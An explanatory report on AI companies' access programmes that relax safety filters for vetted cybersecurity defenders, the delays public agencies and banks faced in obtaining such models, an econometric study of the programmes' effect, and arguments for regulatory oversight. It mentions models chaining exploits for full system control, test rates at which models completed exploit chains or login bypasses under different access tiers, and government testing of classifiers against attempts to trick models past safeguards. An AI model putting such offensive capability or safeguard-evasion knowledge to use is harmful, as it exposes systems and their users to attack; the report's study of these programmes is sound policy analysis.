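# The role of public regulators in industry-led security programmes for frontier AI

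## Private security programmes for frontier AI and the public bodies around them

An access programme is a scheme in which an AI company gives chosen organisations early or less restricted use of a powerful model for security work. Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, run the main ones. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 and has since merged it into a larger Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak Access. In both, the company writes the entry rules, vets applicants and their intended uses, and decides what to publish about the results. Governments buy access, test the models and, in Anthropic's case, help review some applicants. Whether a public body should also oversee the programmes is an open question that depends partly on what these models do.

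### Why companies restrict models that find software flaws

Large programs contain mistakes, and some mistakes let an outsider crash a machine, read private data or take control. A mistake of this kind is a vulnerability, and a working method of abusing it is an exploit. Defenders and attackers both read the code, suspect a flaw and often write an exploit to prove that the flaw is real and see how much damage it could do, but only the defender then repairs it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch text, describes how Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of the programme, combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. The kernel is the core software of most of the world's servers. Anthropic reported the flaws and the maintainers fixed them. Before the fix, anyone else with the same output could have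 used it in an attack.

Many software flaws used to stay hidden because few people had the expertise to find them. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Flaws like these are called zero-days, meaning that the software's maker does not know of them. Once a model makes zero-days easy to find, it matters a good deal who searches first. An attacker can use one immediately, while a defender has to check the finding, tell the maker privately and withhold the details until a repair exists (a practice known as coordinated disclosure), and then wait for the owners of affected machines to install the repair. That delay is the main argument for giving defenders a head start.

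A company can give defenders a head start by keeping a model off general sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It can also sell the model with filters that block security requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the filters on its generally available models block "most cyber work", since a request to examine a flaw reads much the same whoever sends it. The filters therefore stop legitimate security teams too, so an access programme lifts some of the filters for people who pass vetting. A company can also provide results without access to the model. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the worst risk comes from direct access, because it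 lets a user steer the model towards an attack, which someone who receives only a patch cannot do.

Restricting access has drawbacks, and its benefit is temporary. Defenders outside the programme go without the best tools, and a company ends up choosing whom to protect first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, who told reporters in April, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers." The article also reports that some security experts think many of the flaws AI tools find are neither new nor easy to exploit. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. On that estimate, restricted access gives defenders a head start of a year at most, which leaves little time for any public body that wants a role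 in the programme.

### Project Glasswing from April to October 2026

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven named partners. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover members' use of the model during the preview, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It said it aimed to use the model's abilities for defence before similar ones spread, and in the longer run to give defenders a lasting advantage.

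No public body was among the named partners. In the launch text, Anthropic mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities and offered to help federal, state and local representatives assess the risks, but it gave them no formal part in running the programme. It also made two loose commitments to outsiders. The first was to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and the repairs it could disclose. A company's report on itself is weaker than an audit, in which an independent party checks the company's claims against a stated standard using non-public information. The second was a suggestion that "in the medium term" an independent third-party body, bringing together private and public organisations, might be the ideal home for such work, but Anthropic gave no date and named no candidate.

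On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements before it could start (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The first members had come largely from the technology industry; the new ones brought in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. By then the initial group of roughly 50 had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and repairing them, and that it would shift its support accordingly. It said it had still not put the model on general sale because it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough not to hinder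 defenders.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with the Cyber Verification Program, a scheme that loosened the filters on Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the merged programme's three tiers as follows.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it opens | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default limit |
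| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Up to 25 |

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, reported that existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without fresh approval for the models they already used. Anthropic now tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure does not in itself qualify them for the top tier and that Defense Access suits most such operators. Many of the organisations that joined in June were critical infrastructure operators, so some of them may hold wider access than a similar applicant could get today.

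Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to figures released with the merger and reported in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 had so far been rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited group, and Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times larger. Two days later, when it announced further help for infrastructure operators and open-source projects, Anthropic (2026) wrote that partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities over the same six months, but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Both statements can be true because finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until someone repairs it.

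### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began two months before Anthropic's Glasswing and admitted far more people. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) described the pilot, which opened on 5 February 2026. On 14 April, a week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI began extending it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that access should depend on identity checks and other objective criteria, applied increasingly by automated means. On 10 August, OpenAI divided the scheme into two tiers, introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026). Daybreak Blue, open to individuals and organisations, makes certain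 general-purpose models refuse less often. Daybreak Red, which now takes applications only from organisations, adds models specially trained for security work. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support under the title *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Access to the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, is more restricted, which makes the top level of OpenAI's programme rather like Anthropic's. Even organisations with Red access need separate approval for the model, according to OpenAI's help page, and Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported in November that only a small number of customers would have it at first because of the harm it could do if misused.

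The companies' own tests show how much a user's access tier affects what the models will do. OpenAI reported how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or bypassing a login. Its general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Red access. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack scenarios, with five attempts at each. For a user outside the programme, its filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point and four succeeded, according to Pogorelec. The tests differ too much to support a comparison between the companies. In both, though, the lower tier still blocked most of the hardest requests, so a public body with limited staff would do best to look first at who gets into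 the upper tiers.

### Four kinds of public body

Public bodies differ in what they can make a company do, and news reports often blur them together under the word "government".

A regulator has legal power over a company. The clearest example is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Office can formally demand documents or answers from a company and have a model evaluated. The Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can impose fines. The Act does not create a licence, so the Office does not approve models before release, and it has no general power to choose the members of an access programme. The Act's strictest rules cover only systemic-risk models, those whose capabilities are high enough to trigger extra duties. Most duties also begin when a model is placed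 on the market, meaning that a company first makes it available in the EU in the course of business, and it is unclear whether showing a model to a few dozen chosen partners counts.

Public evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under agreements with the companies, but cannot order changes. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects attempts to trick a model past its safeguards. Government testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the system. The arrangement depended on Anthropic's cooperation, because neither institute could have insisted on access or delayed a release over what it found.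 Another part of the US government did have the power to stop a model. An export-control directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, as Anthropic notes on its site.

Cybersecurity agencies, which help defend computer systems, have the most obvious use for what an access programme finds. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) supports the CVE programme, the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that the agency published a plan in September to improve the catalogue's data as entries surged. Outside experts were sceptical and complained, among other things, that CISA had not released the baseline measurements. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to repair their own systems, but it has no general power to make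 a private software maker issue a patch or an AI company share what its model has found. Its EU counterpart, ENISA, depends on the companies' goodwill in much the same way, and waited a long time for access to Anthropic's model.

Financial supervisors oversee banks and the systems that move money between them. The European Central Bank, for example, directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. It can demand information from them, inspect them and require them to manage their technology risks better. It has much less power over AI companies, mainly through the contracts that banks sign with their suppliers, and it cannot order Anthropic or OpenAI to admit a bank to a security programme. This limit matters because JPMorganChase was a launch partner of Glasswing, but most banks were not members, although they run software with the same kinds of flaws.

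### User, tester and supervisor

A public body's type does not determine its role in a given programme, but most often it is a user. Anthropic accepts applications from government teams, including those that test the defences of government systems, and another version of OpenAI's Daybreak help page has a separate application for governments. Axios reported in April that OpenAI was not yet offering its specialised model to US agencies; by September the company had an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* lists the terms as no licence fee, half-price usage and extra support for public-sector defenders. A user protects its own systems and learns from daily work what the model can do, but it also accepts the company's conditions. Anthropic keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access "in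 our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, so an agency that relies on the model to guard its networks has a reason to avoid disputes with the supplier.

The evaluators' agreements with Anthropic made them testers, who learn things that users do not, such as how the safeguards behave under deliberate attack. But testers can learn little from a model about whether the members of the programme built on it deserved admission, whether those members keep their access secure, or what happens to the flaws they report.

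Beyond testing, the US government has some influence over who may use the least restricted models, because Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". In its description of the tier, Anthropic does not name the agency involved or say what happens when it and the government disagree. Other governments have no such role, although the programme has members in more than 15 countries.

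Supervision is the continuing examination of a company by a public body that can demand information and require changes. A supervisor could ask to see the applications that Anthropic turned down, or compare the count of 129,000 flaws with the partners' own records, and the company would have to answer. Neither company's programme description gives any public body this role, and a company that did grant it could later withdraw it, so the power has to come from law.

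## What happened when regulators were left out

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, neither the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, nor its American counterpart, CISA, could use the model. CISA got access in June and ENISA in September, while central bankers in Germany and Britain pressed for wider access on behalf of the banks they oversee. News reports document these dates fairly well but contain little about any harm the delay caused. A detailed statistical study of Project Glasswing appeared in November, but it compares companies with and without the model, not public bodies.

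### ENISA's wait for Mythos

In the week after the launch, Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The talks had given the BSI some understanding of how the model worked but no chance to test it. ENISA declined to say whether it had any contact with the company. The Commission's AI Office spoke regularly with Anthropic under a voluntary code of practice, but Politico got no answer on whether they had discussed Mythos.

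By then the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model and published its assessment. The Decoder attributed the institute's earlier access, which did not come from law, to its technical staff and good relations with the companies. The institute had more than 100 technical staff, could pay above normal public-sector rates and had tested at least 16 models. The AI Office had more than 125 staff, but had recently struggled to recruit and fill senior posts.

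The Commission and Anthropic met four or five times from April onwards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. The Commission still had no access on 6 May, when a European Parliament committee held a hearing on the subject. Anthropic declined to attend, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the committee that her staff's analysis showed "significant capabilities" in the model, but confirmed that the office did not have Mythos itself. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman quoted in LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Also in May, 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, asking that ENISA be given the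 model.

Commission officials flew to San Francisco and met Anthropic on 29 May. Over the following weekend the company told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Glasswing, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. This was an offer, though some headlines treated it as access. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quoted another source at the agency, who said of future access that "this has not yet been confirmed".

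ENISA then waited more than three months. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the wait to months of argument between the parties over the nature and scope of the access, and to a US export-control order in June that forced Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, worldwide. The order was in force for 19 of the 101 days between the report of the offer and the Commission's confirmation on 10 September. After it ended, only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 at first, but by mid-July Anthropic said that it had begun to supply organisations outside the United States. ENISA waited roughly another eight weeks, and none of the parties has explained publicly how much of that time was spent on agreeing the terms, building a secure environment or obtaining American approval.

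ENISA's access in September was also limited. The agency may use Mythos 5 only for defence, and it did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA is testing. The configuration affects how useful the tests are, because a model with its safeguards switched on may refuse the tasks an evaluator wants to measure. Techzine reported, citing an unnamed insider, that the UK institute had not received version 5.1 either. If so, the institute's early access to Mythos Preview did not guarantee it access to the newer version.

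ENISA had a much shorter wait for OpenAI's models. News broke on 11 May that the Commission, still without Mythos, was in talks with OpenAI about a new model with similar abilities. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, had written to the Commission to offer access and said the company was also contacting member states. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week. Regnier told AFP that the agency had received OpenAI's latest models before Mythos 5 (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

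The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. It has never put Mythos 5 on general sale, and giving a foreign agency a model that most customers can't use is a bigger step than giving it a newly released one. OpenAI was also seeking the Commission's favour while its main rival faced public criticism there. Still, ENISA dealt with both companies under the same EU rules, and it waited about a week for OpenAI's model but more than three months after an agreement in principle for Anthropic's. The difference must have come largely from choices made by the companies and the US government. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" for the result and has not said whether its own pressure persuaded Anthropic.

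### CISA's two months outside the programme

An agency in the company's own country can also be left without access to a model. On launch day, an Anthropic official said the company had been briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on the model's risks and benefits, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reported that CISA did not have the model, although the National Security Agency was using it and the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was reportedly evaluating it.

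It is unclear why CISA did not have access to the model. A dispute with Anthropic does not explain it, since the NSA had access even though its parent department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Axios reported that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce and that the White House wanted to cut the agency's budget by as much as $707 million, but could not establish whether this had slowed its efforts to get access. Meanwhile, the White House's national cyber director was negotiating access for civilian agencies more broadly, and the Treasury was also negotiating. CISA may therefore have been waiting for other parts of the government as much as for Anthropic.

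CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the launch, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Defense One (*CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). Infrastructure operators often look to CISA for advice on which threats to deal with first. Until June, companies in Glasswing could see what the model found in their own code, while the agency advising everyone else had only a briefing. About a week after CISA got access, the national cyber director's office had still not set clear parameters for how the agency should use it, so the model may not have been useful to CISA right away.

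### Bank supervisors and the banks they oversee

One bank, JPMorganChase, was among Glasswing's launch partners, and other Wall Street banks had begun testing Mythos internally by 13 April, as Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported. The Bank of England was still planning to discuss Mythos at its regular meetings with financial firms about operational failures. Finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington later that week. Until days earlier, most had expected to talk about the conflict in the Middle East, but Anthropic's model dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, a body of global regulators, said that regulators would have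 to assess the threat quickly.

In Germany, neither the banks nor the BSI could test the model. Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, the German central bank, argued on 21 April that "all relevant institutions should have access" to avoid distorting competition (Bloomberg Law, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). Eight days later, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, urged the Commission and European governments to officially request access from Anthropic or, preferably, from the US government. Meanwhile, the European Central Bank was questioning banks about their preparedness. The banks told Theurer that they understood the threat, but they had no way to find out which of their own weaknesses the model could detect (Canepa, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026).

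American supervisors were in a stronger position. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said by 1 May that US regulators were considering how to approach Mythos in their oversight of banks (Roland, 2026, *US banking regulators mulling how to supervise Anthropic's Mythos AI, Bowman says*). Later that month the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, paused some cyber examinations of the largest lenders. They wanted to give banks time to strengthen their systems while banks and regulators tested the new technology, according to *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams* also reports that the two regulators were running their own trials of Mythos, so the Federal Reserve was no longer left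 out by late May. The pause was a response to the model's abilities and does not show what happens when a supervisor lacks access.

British banks waited longer. On 29 May Bailey said that they still did not have the model. He thought Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" (Reuters, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, 2026). By mid-July very few banks in Britain had access, and most of those were the British operations of American lenders, according to a government adviser on AI cited by Euronext. The head of one of the largest British banks had said the week before that the big domestic lenders still had no timetable. A bank's access in Britain therefore seems to have depended mainly on where its parent company was based. The Bank of England warned and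 lobbied but could not change that. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock*, observed that British officials' warnings about AI had become sharper after the American export order disrupted access.

### Mosk's study of firms with and without access

The supervisors assumed that a bank with the model would be safer than one without it. The best available test of that idea covers software makers rather than banks. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used public records of software flaws to study how early access affected the firms that had it. He assembled 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026, nearly all from the CVE catalogue and the rest from China's national database. His treated group, the firms that received the model, has 13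 members: Anthropic, its eleven named launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small makers of internet routers.

Chinese firms are used for comparison because none of them can have joined Glasswing. Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China from using any of its models. Any large Western firm might have gained access partway through the study, because Anthropic did not name the organisations that joined in June. The Chinese firms did have other AI tools, including capable Chinese models, so the comparison measures the advantage of Mythos over what else was available, not the advantage of AI over no AI.

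The method is called difference-in-differences. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit Mythos with everything that changed in April 2026, including any general rise in bug-hunting. Mosk instead measured how much disclosures changed at the Glasswing firms and how much they changed at the Chinese firms over the same months, and took the gap between the two changes as the effect of access. In its main form the calculation is

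log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × (Glasswing firm with access) + error

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published in a month. The firm effect removes lasting differences, such as Microsoft being much larger than a router maker, and the month effect removes anything that affected all firms at once. What remains in β is the extra growth at the Glasswing firms once they had the model. Using the six months before and after the launch, Mosk estimated β at 0.784. Since the outcome is a logarithm, this means multiplying by e^0.784, or about 2.2. Disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, which at the earlier average of 29 a month comes to some 36 additional flaws per firm per month.

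The estimate is right only if disclosures in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant divergence between them in the months before access, and no effect when he tested a false launch date a year earlier. Two other checks suggest that access raised disclosures, but perhaps did not double them. In the first, he compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese companies, stopping in May before any of them could have joined. The estimate was 0.339, or an increase of about 40%, but that window contains only two months after the launch, which would make a smaller effect unsurprising. In the second, he allowed for a separate change in February, when Anthropic released its public model Claude Opus 4.6, which the Chinese firms could not use either. The effect credited to Mythos then fell to about 63%, although some early Mythos use in March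 was probably counted as part of the February change.

The additional flaws included serious ones. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times relative to the Chinese firms, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without an account about doubled. The companies also found many of the flaws themselves. The average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws a month before access and 32 a month afterwards. The gains were uneven. Google's published flaws rose from 70 a month before the launch to 671 a month between June and September, while the Linux Foundation's rose only from 8.9 to 9.5.

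Mosk also checked whether repairs had slowed. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reported each flaw and when the maker fixed it. Relative to other makers, Glasswing firms took no longer to fix these flaws than before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Suppliers of the Linux operating system passed on repairs for Glasswing firms' flaws as quickly as before, with a median of one day. But a flaw enters these figures only after someone has disclosed it and, usually, repaired it. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that partners had found by early June. His data could therefore miss a large backlog of unrepaired flaws.

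The response of outside researchers matters for fairness. Many of them earn money by reporting flaws to large companies, and none outside the Glasswing firms had Mythos. After the launch, researchers who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Firms without Mythos thus seem to have gained some extra scrutiny from researchers it had displaced. Mosk acknowledges that part of the 57% drop may continue a decline that began in 2025.

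### A smaller share of flaws exploited, but not fewer attacks

More disclosure can help attackers, because publishing a flaw shows them where to look and many users are slow to install fixes. Mosk therefore checked catalogues of flaws known to have been used in real attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

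The two-thirds fall in the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited does not show that attacks fell by as much. Suppose a group of firms discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit 1.4% of them, or 1.4 flaws. With a better search tool, the firms then disclose 250, and attackers exploit 0.5%, or 1.25 flaws. The share has fallen by almost two thirds, but the number of exploited flaws has barely changed. A falling share can mean that attackers have fewer openings, or only that the firms have disclosed many more flaws that attackers were never using.

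Mosk tested the number of exploited flaws directly and found no significant change. He had to limit the test to the 26 large non-Chinese companies, because catalogues record attacks on Chinese products much later and his sample contained too few of them. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' newly disclosed flaws a month within three months of publication. Because there were so few cases, the 95% interval for the three-month estimate runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%. The interval for the one-month estimate is wider and includes a doubling. The data therefore show no clear change, but they don't establish that attacks stayed level.

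Mosk also measured how often newly disclosed flaws were zero-days, which he defines more narrowly than usual as flaws that attackers were already exploiting by the day of disclosure. The chance that a new flaw was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and by about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese ones. This drop is consistent with Mythos helping defenders reach such flaws before attackers did, but it would also occur without any such success. Companies often learn of an exploited flaw by detecting the attack, whereas a model finds flaws by reading code. A flood of flaws found by scanning therefore lowers the exploited share "almost mechanically", as Mosk puts it, and the number of flaws already under attack did not change.

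Overall, Mosk still concludes that access let defenders remove hidden flaws before attackers used them. As further evidence, he cites a public scoring system that predicts how likely each flaw is to be exploited. It rated the new flaws about as dangerous as earlier ones, so more disclosures should have brought more attacks, but he found no sign of an increase. The argument is reasonable, though the early scores rest largely on a flaw's visible features and so partly measure how dangerous it looks. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share "suggestive rather than established" and attributes it to dilution. He expects any real reduction to take longer to appear, because attackers had largely developed the exploits they used between April and September before the programme began. There is good evidence that the programme uncovered serious flaws and that attackers did not rush to use them, but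 not yet that attacks fell.

These results do not measure the effect of leaving regulators out. Mosk compared firms that had the model with firms that did not, and no regulator supervised the programme for any of the 13, so there is no supervised group to compare them with. The study also has little bearing on the supervisors' worries about banks, because neither JPMorganChase, the only bank in the treated group, nor the five American banks in the comparison group published any vulnerabilities in the period. Banks mostly write software for their own use, and flaws in it rarely reach a public catalogue.

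### Documented effects and argued ones

The record suggests that public bodies that were left out got information late and depended on others' consent for access. ENISA began testing a Mythos model 156 days after companies had publicly started using one, and by then a newer version existed. The BSI could describe how Mythos worked but not what it would find, and German supervisors had to question banks about a threat that neither side could measure. ENISA needed Anthropic's agreement to get access, on terms that the company negotiated. For British banks, the US government's approval mattered at least as much as Anthropic's. An agency in this position can't set its own timetable, and it may hesitate to criticise a company whose goodwill it needs for access to the next model, although no report shows that any agency held back for this reason.

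The delay may also have weakened Europe's defences, but the evidence is thin. Many European officials believed it did, because flaws found under Glasswing were in software that European banks and governments use. But a repair issued by Microsoft or Google also protects European customers, whether or not ENISA has seen the model. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament's hearing that companies were already repairing their software successfully with less sophisticated AI. Despina Spanou, a Commission official, told the same hearing that Europe should not neglect basic security measures, some of which member states had yet to write into national law. These reports contain no example of an attack that earlier access for a public body would have prevented.

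Some also argue that leaving regulators out made the allocation of access unfair. American banks had the model months before most European ones, and Anthropic chose its launch partners alone. It is less clear whether the delay harmed the banks that had to wait, or whether a regulator would have chosen differently. A European regulator might have pushed for European banks, but an American one might have chosen much the same partners as Anthropic. The US government took part in decisions about access from June onwards, which made foreigners wait longer.

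Studying this question would require otherwise similar cases in which public bodies were involved to different degrees. Their involvement varied somewhat in late April 2026.

| Country | Public bodies | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA using the model, CAISI reportedly testing it, CISA only briefed | JPMorganChase and other large banks testing it |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute had tested it | British banks waiting |
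| Germany | BSI in talks, without testing | German banks waiting |

Three countries are far too few for a statistical comparison, and they differ in many other ways. Researchers could instead track individual flaws, recording when the company learned of each one, when a public body learned of it, when that body warned anyone, and when the owners of affected machines installed the repair. They could then test whether warnings and repairs came sooner where an agency had early access. Mosk's data don't show when public bodies learned of flaws or issued warnings, and he did not observe installation. Anthropic and its partners hold much of the missing information, so such a study would need their consent unless a regulator could demand the records.

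Timing also makes the agencies' contribution hard to measure. CISA received Mythos Preview within about two weeks of Glasswing's June expansion, and ENISA received Mythos 5 within days of GPT-6 Astra. A simple before-and-after comparison could not separate any improvement in defence due to the agency from improvement due to the new members or the new model. A planned trial would avoid this problem, for example by sharing findings with agencies in some sectors a few months before others, but a public body would need a role in the programme from the start.

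## Whether public bodies should oversee these programmes

Nobody has measured what a regulator would add to an access programme, so the case for oversight rests mainly on arguments about incentives, knowledge and power. Some people use "oversight" to mean a government deciding whether a company may release a model, while others mean a public body checking how a company runs an existing programme. Several common objections to oversight are serious if a government approves models in advance, but weak if it only inspects a company's records.

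### Harm that falls on other people

When someone misuses a model obtained through an access programme, outsiders are likely to suffer most of the damage, such as the patients of a hospital whose systems stop working. The company running the programme bears part of the cost through lawsuits and lost customers. If that part is small, the company has too little reason to spend money on safety, even if it is competent and acts in good faith.

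An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that stricter checks on members would cost $50 million and cut the chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point. One per cent of $10 billion is $100 million, so the checks are worth $100 million to society, a net gain of $50 million. A company that bears a fifth of the loss saves only $20 million on average. It would be $30 million worse off after paying for the checks, and if it looks only at its own costs, it won't pay. In general, such a company buys a safeguard only when

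cost < share of the loss it bears × cut in probability × size of the loss

With these figures, any safeguard that costs between $20 million and $100 million is worth having but unprofitable for the company. The company would buy the $50 million checks only if it bore more than half of the loss.

Liability law could make the company pay for more of the harm from an attack. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, opposes blanket protection from responsibility for severe harms. But a victim would first have to trace the attack to the programme, and no company can pay more than it owns. A company may also restrain itself, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* accepts that Anthropic's choices appear reasonable but argues that the next company's might not be.

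A regulator can also get this calculation wrong. It would take the blame for an attack by a member it had let through but get little credit for flaws that defenders found sooner, so it might demand a $150 million safeguard for the same $100 million benefit. Nobody can observe the one percentage point directly, either. If the true figure were 0.4 points, the checks would be worth $40 million and nobody should buy them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes that regulators often lack the information to make such trade-offs well, a point he links to the economist Friedrich Hayek. The example therefore gives a reason to expect companies to spend too little, but it doesn't show how much a regulator should require. To work that out, a regulator would need the company's own records of misuse and near misses, which is an argument for giving it the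 power to demand information before the power to order particular safeguards.

### Money, priority and claims that nobody can check

Companies also earn money from the programmes they judge. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that a developer with a commercial reason to launch will design its tests to confirm that a product is ready rather than to find as many failures as possible. Most of the paper's evidence concerns harm to children and old people, but the same incentive applies to security programmes. Anthropic and OpenAI subsidise defenders' use of their models, and a member that comes to rely on a model may stay as a paying customer. A finding that the programme had admitted careless members would hurt sales.

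Some critics call the alarm over Mythos a marketing device. Singh, who wrote about Glasswing and antitrust law for the website ProMarket, recalls that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous and that the predicted large-scale harm never came. That suspicion is hard to sustain for Mythos because people have since used it to find many serious flaws. But the conflict of interest remains, because a company with a useful programme can exaggerate the results or overlook a member's lax practices.

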